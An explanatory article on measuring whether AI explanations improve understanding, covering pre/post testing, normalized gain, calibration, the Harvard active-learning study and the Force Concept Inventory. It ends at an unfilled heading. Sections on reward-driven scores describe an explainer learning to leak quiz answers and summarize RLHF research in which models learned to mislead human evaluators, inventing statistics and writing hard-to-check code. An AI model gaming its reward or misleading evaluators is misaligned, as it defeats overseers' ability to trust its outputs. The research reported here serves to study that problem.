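# Testing whether AI explanations improve understanding: methods from education research

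## What it means to test understanding apart from confidence

Education researchers judge an explanation by questioning learners before and after they receive it and looking at what changed. The practice developed around teachers, textbooks and, later, videos, but it applies just as well to AI chatbots, which many people now ask to explain things. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share was a third in 2024. Pew's full report on the survey, *Americans and AI* (2026), adds that about a quarter of Americans use a chatbot daily and that searching for information is a top use.

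Suppose someone asks a chatbot how refrigerators work. It explains that a fluid evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet and absorbs heat there. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot, and the vapour condenses in pipes at the back, releasing heat into the room. The fluid returns through a narrow valve. The person finds this clear. Later a friend asks whether leaving the refrigerator door open would cool the kitchen. It would warm the kitchen, because the refrigerator only moves heat from one set of pipes to the other, both sets are now open to the same room, and the electricity that drives the compressor ends up as extra heat. Some people who found the explanation clear will work this out, but others will say that the kitchen would cool and may be just as confident.

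In this story, the chatbot is the explainer and the person asking is the learner. A teacher, a video or a text can also be the explainer. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, describes an "illusion of understanding" as a mismatch between how well learners believe they understand something and what an objective test of their knowledge shows.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) ran an experiment close to the refrigerator case. They randomly assigned 85 participants, most of them students at European universities, to one of four versions of a chatbot. Participants had six to eight minutes to question the chatbot about an academic concept until they felt they understood it. They then rated their understanding on a five-point scale and answered an open question, which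 a researcher graded from 0 to 3 against a marking scheme. People who used an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on average and scored 1.90 on the question. People who used a version that demanded more mental effort rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. However, grades on this question did not differ reliably across the four groups (p = 0.156, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in six), so the mismatch between self-ratings and grades is suggestive at most.

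Some studies record only participants' own ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed 128 people visualizations of how an AI system reached its outputs, with and without an AI-written explanation, and measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. The explanations raised both. The participants may have learned something, but those two ratings don't show whether they did.

### What counts as understanding

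Recall is a poor test of understanding, because a learner can repeat "the vapour condenses at the back" without being able to use it. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, adopt the education researcher David Perkins's criterion that people show understanding when they can think and act flexibly around what they know. In practice, researchers check whether a learner can answer questions that the explanation did not cover, explain the matter to someone else, predict what will happen in a new case, or act on the knowledge. For example, a learner might predict what happens when the refrigerator door is left open, or leave a gap behind the refrigerator so that the heat can escape.

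Buschmeier and colleagues also separate knowing that, which they call comprehension, from knowing how, which they call enabledness. Each can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles, repeating a verse while a counter stays above zero. A learner with shallow comprehension can say that the program prints the song, while one with deeper comprehension notices that one line will read "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the plural requires deeper enabledness. The two kinds of knowledge usually grow together, but a person can have one without the other. Native English speakers choose correctly between "I eat" and "I am eating" but often cannot say why, and someone may know a great deal about spinning wheels and fibres and still make bad yarn.

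A tester therefore has to decide what the explanation was for. Many people who ask about a refrigerator want one fact or one action, and an explanation that gives them this would still fail a test of deep understanding. Buschmeier and colleagues suspect that people misjudge their comprehension more often than their enabledness. That seems plausible, since people find out immediately when a repair fails but may hold a wrong theory of refrigerators for years without noticing.

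The refrigerator explanation concerns the world outside the chatbot. Explainable AI research instead aims to make AI systems themselves understandable, as Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) describe it. In an example from Buschmeier and colleagues, a bank's system rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks which changes to income, loan amount or term would have reversed the decision. The applicant needs to understand the system, and a natural test is whether they can predict its next decision. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) calls systems that help people understand things "Explanatory AI" to distinguish them from explainable AI. The distinction also affects how explanations can be checked, because a physics textbook can be used to check the chatbot's account of refrigerators but not a system's account of its own workings.

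### Measuring a change

A single test after an explanation can't separate what learners gained from what they already knew. Researchers therefore test learners before and after the explanation, using the same or matched questions. Scores can still rise for other reasons, such as learners remembering the questions, looking things up between tests, or trying harder the second time. To account for this, researchers add a control group that takes both tests but gets either no explanation or an alternative one, such as a textbook page. They assign learners to groups at random so that the groups have similar motivation and prior knowledge, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

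The choice of control group determines what an experiment can show. All four groups in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study had a chatbot, so the results compare styles of chatbot but don't show whether any of them works better than a page of text.

Ten points of improvement mean one thing for a class that began at 20% and another for a class that began at 85%, with only 15 points left to win. The physicist Richard Hake, in a survey of introductory mechanics courses, divided the improvement by the room left for it:

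normalized gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (maximum score − pre-test)

Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class whose average score rises from 44% to 63%. The class gained 19 of a possible 56 points, a normalized gain of 0.34. Hake called a course's gain low if it was below 0.3 and high if it was above 0.7.

Most other education researchers prefer an effect size, which divides a difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

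effect size = (average of one set of scores − average of the other) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 20 points, a ten-point difference is an effect size of 0.5. The difference can be between one group's scores before and after, or between two groups' post-test scores. The choice between effect size and normalized gain can change a conclusion. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, applied both measures to the scores of 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalized gain favours groups that start high. For example, a group that goes from 20% to 30% has a normalized gain of 0.125, while a group that goes from 80% to 90% has a normalized gain of 0.5. If both groups' scores have the same standard deviation, their effect sizes are identical.

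Neither measure involves confidence. To include it, researchers measure calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Learners state how confident they are in each answer as a percentage, and someone who is 70% sure of a set of answers and gets 70% of them right is well calibrated. Average confidence minus the percentage correct gives overconfidence in percentage points. This calculation only works if both numbers are on the same scale. Eleftheriou and colleagues' figures can suggest overconfidence but not measure its size, because a self-rating of 4.65 out of 5 is not a forecast of a grade out of 3.

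### Two explainers compared

Imagine that researchers randomly assign learners to two chatbots, A and B, and test them before and after on the same topic.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, before → after | 40% → 70% | 40% → 45% |
| Average confidence, before → after | 50% → 70% | 50% → 85% |
| Normalized gain | 30/60 = 0.50 | 5/60 = 0.08 |
| Overconfidence after | 70 − 70 = 0 points | 85 − 45 = 40 points |

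Both groups began 10 points overconfident. Explainer A closed that gap, and Explainer B widened it to 40 points. If we surveyed learners only on how sure they felt, we would choose B, because it raised confidence by 35 points and A raised it by 20. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size between the two groups on the post-test is (70 − 45)/20 = 1.25 in A's favour, which is very large by the usual conventions. If a control group with no explanation also rose from 40% to 45% from seeing the questions twice, then B taught learners nothing.

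Purely random guessing inflates test scores but does not change the normalized gain. Suppose each question has four options and learners pick at random when they do not know the answer. A group that knows 20% of the answers then scores 40%, because it guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, and a group that knows 60% scores 70%. Explainer A therefore moved its learners from knowing 20% of the answers to knowing 60%. That is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the normalized gain is still 0.50, although the raw gain of 30 points understates the true gain of 40. Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2014) make the general point in *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* that comparing scores before and after cancels the inflation from guessing. Real learners do not guess at random when a wrong option matches what they already believe, and Madsen and colleagues note that students often score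 well below chance for that reason.

The averages also hide variation among learners and answers. A normalized gain of 0.50 could mean that every learner made half the possible improvement, or that half the class mastered the topic and the other half learned nothing. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) addresses this by ordering students by pre-test score and plotting how much each part of that range contributed to the total gain. Explainer A's overconfidence score of zero could likewise come from a group in which half the learners were far too sure and the other half far too timid. Or each learner could have put 70% on every answer, which would be perfectly calibrated on average but wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

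### Whether a score means what it seems to mean

A test is reliable if a learner would get about the same score on another day or with similar questions. Validity is whether the score justifies the conclusion someone draws from it. A quiz on the names of refrigerator parts could be very reliable but still be a bad basis for concluding that a learner understands where the heat goes.

Koretz (2019), in *Measuring Postsecondary Achievement*, traces much of the difficulty to sampling. People want to draw a conclusion about a large domain, such as school mathematics, but a test covers only a small part of it. The part of the Massachusetts mathematics test used to decide whether students have mastered enough for a high school diploma has 42 questions. A different 42 would give somewhat different scores, which is a problem of reliability. If the questions leave out something that matters to the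 conclusion, or if scores depend on something irrelevant, such as skill with a particular question format, that is a problem of validity.

Two reputable tests of the same subject can give very different results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests national samples of US pupils. Between 1990 and 2007, fourth-grade mathematics scores on its main version rose by more than 0.84 standard deviations, while scores on the version that its makers keep unchanged for long periods rose about half as much. Koretz knows of no convincing explanation for the difference.

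Gains are less reliable than scores because the difference between a pre-test and a post-test includes the luck in both. A learner who drops from 90% to 80%, perhaps through one careless answer on a ten-question test, has a normalized gain of −1. Averages over many learners are much more reliable, so a study of an explainer should base its conclusions on group averages and conclude little from any one person's gain.

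Education research offers four kinds of test suited to evaluating explanations. A concept inventory is a research-based multiple-choice test of a few core ideas, whose wrong options, called distractors, are common misconceptions. A misconception probe is a question designed to reveal a specific false belief. The open-door question, for example, tests for the belief that a refrigerator produces cold. A transfer test uses problems that differ from those the explainer worked through, either in surface details (near transfer) or in setting or task (far transfer). In teach-back, learners explain the topic in their own words and someone scores their explanation.

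### When the score earns a reward

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to raise the score for its own sake. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Around the same time, the social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more its use distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

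Koretz's account of sampling explains why this happens with tests. Each piece of knowledge or skill has one weight in the test and another in the conclusion people want to draw, and many things that matter to the conclusion aren't tested at all. When nobody is under pressure to raise scores, performance on the tested part is a fair guide to the rest. But a reward for the score depends only on the test's weights. Suppose an explainer earns a bonus for results on a ten-question refrigerator quiz. The easiest way to earn it is to give learners the ten answers. The quiz would still be perfectly reliable, since the learners would get ten out of ten again tomorrow.

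An explainer can learn to leak answers without intending to cheat, because a training process that reinforces whatever raised an AI system's score will reinforce leaking answers as readily as good teaching. Rewarding confidence instead of correct answers does not solve the problem, since Explainer B already scores higher than Explainer A on confidence.

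## The feeling of learning against measured learning: the Harvard physics classes

Explainers A and B are invented, but real teaching can produce a similar reversal. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished physics lectures at Harvard with classes in which students had to attempt the problems themselves. Students learned more when they attempted the problems, but felt they had learned less.

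### Two ways to teach the same problems

The researchers ran the experiment in week 12 of an introductory mechanics course, over two semesters, with 149 students in total. They randomly divided the students into two groups, each with an instructor the students had not met before. In the first class, on static equilibrium (how forces balance on an object at rest), one group had an active class and the other a lecture. The groups swapped methods for the next class, on fluids, so the researchers could compare each student under both methods.

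Both instructors used the same slides and gave out the same handouts, which had key equations, sample problems and blank space for the solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and offering help. The instructor then presented the same full solution as in the lecture. The instructor talked for about half of the active class, so the main difference was whether students attempted a problem before hearing the answer.

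At the end of each class, students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class." They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. A member of the team who had not seen the slides or handouts wrote the questions from a list of learning objectives. The instructors never saw the questions, so they couldn't teach to the test.

Students' test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class outscored about two-thirds of the students in the lecture but had a weaker feeling of learning than about 70% of them. The pattern held for both topics, and the instructors swapped roles between them, so a more gifted instructor or an easier topic can't explain it.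 But the students took the test minutes after the class, so the experiment doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated." This is true of the comparison between the two teaching methods, but it doesn't mean that the students who felt they learned the most in a given class learned the least.

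### Why a smooth lecture feels like learning

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of the gap to fluency, or how easily people seem to take in information. A good lecturer makes a problem look easy, and students take that ease as a sign that they have learned to solve it. Struggling with the same problem in a group makes them aware of what they don't understand. The researchers interviewed 17 of the students afterwards. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

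The survey answers fit this account. Students who agreed that the instructor was effective at teaching reported a feeling of learning about half a standard deviation higher than those who did not. Interviewees took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. Once the researchers controlled for students' ratings of the instructor, the type of class no longer predicted the feeling of learning. This is weak evidence about causes, since feeling that they have learned a lot gives students a reason to call the instructor effective.

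Deslauriers and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Shana Carpenter and colleagues that is stronger evidence because it varied fluency directly. Students watched a five-minute video in which the lecturer either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and haltingly while avoiding eye contact. Those who saw the fluent version thought they would remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

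Beginners are especially easy to mislead in this way, because judging whether an answer is right takes much the same knowledge as producing it. In the Harvard data, the feeling of learning tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics when they started. People who ask a chatbot for an explanation are often beginners, and the chatbot's prose is usually fluent whether or not the content is right.

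Students can also feel that they learn more from active teaching. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly the same design as the Harvard study, in which 146 medical students learned about hypertension and reading electrocardiograms. After the active session, their test scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher than after the passive one, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. These students had already encountered team-based learning in their first year, and they spent only a minute or two on each question before the instructor explained it. The sessions may therefore have caused less of the frustration that the Harvard students described, though the trial did not test this.

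On the other hand, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey of students in many courses, with results that agree with Harvard's. In courses with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot. Given these mixed results, a high rating can accompany either more learning or less, so we can't correct for the problem by treating low ratings as a sign of more learning.

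### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate their understanding of everyday mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
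3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the illusion.

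One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. In Buschmeier and colleagues' terms, a person may report enabledness as comprehension. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily tell them. If so, chatbot users might rate their understanding highly in part because the answer is still on the screen.

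A fall in self-ratings shows that people changed their minds about how well they understand, but only a test can show that the lower rating is closer to the truth. Still, the procedure suggests an easy way to improve surveys about AI explanations, which is to have learners explain how the refrigerator works before they rate their understanding.

### How researchers grade AI explanations

Many studies of AI explanations still rely on opinions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* describes earlier work that asked people how clear, easy to use or convincing they found AI-written explanations. Its own experiment also relied on ratings. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations for seven charts and images, each showing what had influenced an AI system's predictions. On a five-point scale, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the explanations,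 and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

One image showed a circuit board with a heatmap, on which yellow marked the areas that had most influenced the model's assessment. According to the AI-written explanation, the heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly but not what the defect is. The researchers could have asked participants whether the yellow patch identifies the type of defect, or shown them a misleading explanation and counted how many noticed, but they did neither. They acknowledge that they did not measure comprehension, error detection or reliance on the system, and that their results could reflect either real understanding or an illusion of it.

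The same explanation ended by saying that heatmaps had raised inspectors' defect detection from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. That sentence alone could make someone trust the system more without helping them understand the heatmap. The added text also did not reliably increase the time people spent on each page, so it is unclear how closely they read it.

Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, recorded both confidence and test scores. 273 psychology students read six passages of about 900 words each. After each passage, they predicted what percentage of questions they would get right on a multiple-choice test. Klopukh then gave them five more minutes with each passage, randomly assigning them to re-read it, review it alongside a study guide written by ChatGPT, or fill in a version of the guide with 20 blanks. The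 students then made new predictions and took a test with 13 questions per passage.

The study guides did not raise scores above those of students who simply re-read, although students found the guides more enjoyable and engaging. Because predictions and scores were both percentages, Klopukh could measure overconfidence directly:

| | Overconfidence in first prediction | Overconfidence in second prediction |
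|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | 5 points | 11 points |
| Ordinary study guide | 8 points | 15 points |
| Guide with blanks | 6 points | 6 points |

In the first column, Klopukh compared students' early predictions with scores they earned after more study, because they took only one test, at the end. If the extra study taught them anything, they were more overconfident at the start than these figures suggest. The second column does not have this problem, and its figures are better for the guide with blanks.

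Filling in blanks may have limited students' confidence by showing them what they didn't know. Students who used the fill-in-the-blank guide did better than those with the ordinary guide only on questions whose answers had appeared in the blanks. A researcher who tested only those questions would have overestimated the guide's benefit.

### When approval is the training signal

Developers also use ratings to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

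*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more accurate or only more convincing. The models were small even then and are now several generations old. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

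For the story questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
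| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than chance. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. In programming, it wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few simple checks evaluators tried.

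A later re-examination casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, which they estimate made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model did not receive the stories. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

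Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often face the same limits.

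Many learners are in much the same position as that reward model. Someone who asks a chatbot how a refrigerator works usually can't check the answer against what they already know, so they have to judge it largely by how it sounds. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems optimised for user feedback. Approval can also be a poor guide to learning when an explanation contains no errors. Everything in the Harvard lecture may have been correct, but students still learned less from it than from the class they liked less.

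### What ratings are good for

Ratings are easier to collect than test scores. A single rating question works for any topic, takes seconds to answer and needs no answer key, whereas a good test takes time to write. Even judging whether an AI's answer is correct can require experts working without a time limit, which Wen and colleagues describe as too expensive to do at scale.

Feelings about learning can also affect what people do next. Deslauriers and colleagues warn that students who wrongly believe they are not learning will manage their own studying less well. They also cite research in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lecturing, many of them because students complained. Boedeker and colleagues argue that students' perceptions affect how willingly they engage with a new curriculum. Neither experiment tracked whether students who gave higher ratings studied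 more afterwards, so this part of the defence is plausible but not well tested here.

These arguments support using ratings to estimate whether people will keep using an explainer, and to find explanations that people can't follow. Ratings can also help choose between explainers whose users score equally well on a test. For example, students in Klopukh's experiment scored about the same with a study guide as with re-reading, so it would be reasonable to offer them the guide they enjoyed. But ratings can't show which explainer teaches more, and Deslauriers and colleagues urge caution about student evaluations of professors for the same reason.

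If an explainer teaches well but gets poor ratings, telling learners why it teaches the way it does may raise the ratings without making it smoother and less demanding. In a later Harvard course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester describing the evidence for active learning and explaining why fluency can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved. The course had no comparison group, so some students' views might have improved without the talk.

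## Concept inventories: the Force Concept Inventory

The Harvard researchers wrote a new 12-question test for each class. The scores were enough to compare two ways of teaching that class, but teachers elsewhere could not use them as a benchmark. Concept inventories are tests that many teachers give with the same questions, so scores can be compared across classes. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which tests Newtonian mechanics, the basic physics of force and motion. The physicist David Hestenes and two high-school teachers, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer, published it in 1992.

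### How to build an inventory

Madsen and colleagues describe how researchers typically develop an inventory. In outline, they:

1. choose a few ideas that experts consider essential to the subject;
2. interview learners, or ask them open questions, to find out what they believe about those ideas;
3. write multiple-choice questions whose distractors state the common wrong beliefs in learners' own words;
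4. try the questions on other learners, who talk through their reasoning, and ask experts to check the answers;
5. give the test to large groups and calculate statistics for each question;
6. revise the questions and test them again.

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) divides the concept of force into six parts, including each of Newton's three laws and the way forces combine. It also lists 28 misconceptions and notes which wrong options suggest each one. About half of the inventory's questions came from an earlier test, for which Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun had interviewed students at length. The current version dates from 1995 and has 30 questions with five options each.

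The following question works like those on the FCI but is not one of them. A child pushes a sledge across level ice and lets go. The sledge glides on, gradually slowing. Which horizontal forces act on it as it glides?

| Option | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| Only friction and air resistance, both acting backwards | The learner may know that an object needs a force to change its motion, but not to keep moving |
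| Friction, and a fading forward force left over from the push | The learner thinks a push puts something into an object that keeps it going until it runs out. Hestenes and colleagues call this "impetus" |
| Friction, and a steady forward force that is stronger | The learner thinks that anything moving must have a force driving it along |
| None: the sledge slows because it is heavy | The learner thinks that mass by itself brings things to a stop |

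Hestenes and colleagues report that most physics professors at first find the FCI's questions too trivial to be informative, and are then shocked by how badly their own students do.

Interviews showed that wrong answers are more informative than right ones. Swackhamer asked 20 students to explain their choices. Students who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option, but those who did not fairly often chose the right one for a bad reason. One question, for example, was meant to test how two forces combine, but a student who believed that only the stronger force matters could also choose the right answer. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score below about 80% as an upper limit on what a student understands. They also dropped two problems from a draft because students misread them more often than not.

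Statistics can reveal weak questions too. Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, describe a widely used model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the learner's ability θ, the question's difficulty b and its discrimination a:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A learner whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 2, a learner one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a learner one unit below has a 12% chance, so the question separates them well. If a is 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%, so a tester learns little from the answer about who understands. Researchers can also check whether a question is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. Stewart and colleagues cite a study that found eight FCI questions substantially biased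 towards men and two towards women, and proposed a 19-question version without the biased questions and those that worked poorly.

### Hake's survey of 62 courses

FCI scores soon contradicted some teachers' impressions of their own teaching. Eighteen Arizona high-school teachers attended a six-week summer workshop on a method that Wells had developed, in which students learn through laboratory work and discussion. The teachers were enthusiastic and felt that the workshop had greatly improved their teaching. But when Hestenes and colleagues compared the teachers' student scores from the years before and after the workshop, only a couple of teachers had improved significantly. Students in the teachers' regular classes went from 27% to 48% on average, a normalized gain of 0.29. Wells's own regular class, with only 18 students, went from 28% to 64%, a gain of 0.50. Hestenes and colleagues suspected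 that the teachers had concentrated on the computers and activities and missed the ideas that made the method work.

*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) made the comparison on a much larger scale, with scores on the FCI or its predecessor from 6,542 students in 62 high school, college and university courses. Hake classified a course as traditional if its instructor reported relying mainly on lectures, labs with step-by-step instructions, and exams that students could pass by applying standard procedures. Interactive courses made substantial use of activities in which students got immediate feedback by discussing their ideas with each other or an instructor. Hake calculated each course's normalized gain from its average scores.

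| | Traditional courses | Interactive courses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of courses | 14 | 48 |
| Number of students | 2,084 | 4,458 |
| Average normalized gain | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation across courses | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The interactive courses achieved about half of the possible improvement on average, and the traditional ones less than a quarter. All 14 traditional courses and seven of the interactive ones had gains below 0.3, and no course reached 0.7.

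Some teachers worried that time spent on concepts would leave students worse at solving problems. Thirty of the courses also gave a separate problem-solving test, and their average scores on it had a correlation of 0.91 with their FCI averages. Some of this correlation is because strong students do well on both tests, but interactive courses also generally did better on the problems than traditional courses with similar students.

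According to Madsen and colleagues, these results inspired many physics instructors to give the FCI to their own students and then to replace traditional lectures with interactive teaching. The FCI also became a model for other tests. By 2014, physics and astronomy alone had more than 60 concept inventories.

### Disputes about the survey and the score

Hake asked for data in talks and on e-mail lists, and acknowledged that teachers with high gains were more likely to send theirs. Hake thought this mattered little because the survey was meant to find out whether interactive methods can produce much higher gains, not how well the average course does. But keen or expert teachers may be more likely to adopt new methods, and they might have had high gains without them. Eight of the 12 courses with gains of at least 0.60 had an instructor who had published on physics education.

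Hake also compared courses within the same institution, and in six such comparisons the interactive courses' gains were higher by 0.23 to 0.33. Differences between institutions are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though differences between teachers could still matter. The Harvard experiment provides better evidence of cause because it assigned students at random and had both instructors teach both ways. It found an effect in the same direction as Hake's. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because Hake's figure of almost two standard deviations uses the spread of course averages, which vary much less than individual students do.

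A second dispute concerns normalized gain itself. Hake favoured it partly because it was almost unrelated to pre-test scores across the 62 courses, with a correlation of 0.02. But later data from Nissen and colleagues show that it favours groups that start high. They also cite a study in which classes with higher pre-test averages had higher normalized gains, and another in which men seemed to learn more than women by normalized gain but not by exams, course grades or other measures of gain. Coletta and Steinert (2020) defend the measure in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) also defend it, in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, and connect it with estimates of how fast students learn.

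Random assignment avoids most of this problem because the groups start with similar scores, so either measure will usually rank them in the same order. The choice of measure matters more when two explainers have different audiences. If normalized gain favours people who already know a lot, an explainer that attracts them could get a better result.

The most basic dispute is about what an FCI score measures. In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller used factor analysis on students' FCI answers to look for groups of questions that the same students tend to get right. If the FCI measured six parts of the concept of force, there would be six such groups, they reasoned. They found two groups in the answers of 145 high-school students and one in the answers of 750 university students, and concluded that the questions "appear to be only loosely related to each other".

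In *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes and Halloun (1995) replied that the six parts describe Newton's theory, not how students think. Students who have not learned the theory hold vague and inconsistent beliefs, so there is no reason to expect their answers to fall into six groups. The total score still measures how far their thinking is from Newton's.

Heller and Huffman then pointed to 103 university students who had scored above 85%. Even among these students, right answers to different questions were barely correlated, and they took this to suggest that a high score does not show a coherent understanding. In *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes objected that correlations mean little when nearly everyone is right. If 499 out of 500 students get two questions right and one gets both wrong, the correlation is 1. If 498 get both right and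 the other two each miss a different question, it is −0.002. This is a good answer to Heller and Huffman's argument, but it doesn't show that the high scorers understand mechanics. For that, Halloun and Hestenes rely on interviews and on the students' results in other tests.

Studies with much larger samples have not found the six parts either. Stewart and colleagues analysed 4,716 post-tests and found nine groups of questions, partly because some questions share an introduction and others are near-duplicates. After they removed those questions, six groups remained, but these had little to do with the general structure of Newtonian mechanics. Huffman and Heller nevertheless agreed with the FCI's developers that it was the best test available for evaluating introductory courses. The evidence supports using the total score to compare courses, but gives less reason to trust a score on the few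 questions about one law.

### Grading an AI explanation with an inventory

Researchers could test an AI tutor that teaches a whole mechanics course by randomly assigning students to the tutor or to ordinary teaching and giving everyone the FCI before and after the course. To measure calibration too, they could ask students how sure they are of each answer.

The FCI is much less suitable for testing a single explanation. Harvard students took 23 minutes on average to complete it, so taking it twice would take much longer than reading a chatbot's answer. The effect on scores would also be small, since an entire conventional course at Arizona State University raised the average only from 52% to 63%. If an explanation of Newton's third law raised the average by two points, and scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, as they did at the end of that course, researchers comparing post-test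 scores would need about 1,300 learners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use only the questions about the third law, but Hestenes and Halloun advise against splitting up the test because the parts are less reliable than the whole.

For most topics that people ask chatbots about, researchers would have to build a new inventory. For the refrigerator example, they might choose three ideas: a refrigerator moves heat, evaporation absorbs heat, and the energy that enters through the plug must end up somewhere. They would then ask people what happens inside a refrigerator and why its back is warm. Some might say that the machine produces cold, or that the heat comes only from the motor and not from inside the cabinet. The researchers would use those beliefs as distractors in the question about leaving the door open, and would still have to test the question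 on other people.

Building a concept inventory takes a lot of work. Researchers at the University of Trento recently developed the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which covers how motion looks to moving observers. It has only 21 questions, but creating it involved interviews, expert review, pilot studies and statistical analysis, and 267 first-year students took it over several years. Nobody could do this for every question people ask a chatbot. Researchers could do it for a sample of topics, but they would then have to assume that an explainer does about as well on the rest.

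### Language models as question writers

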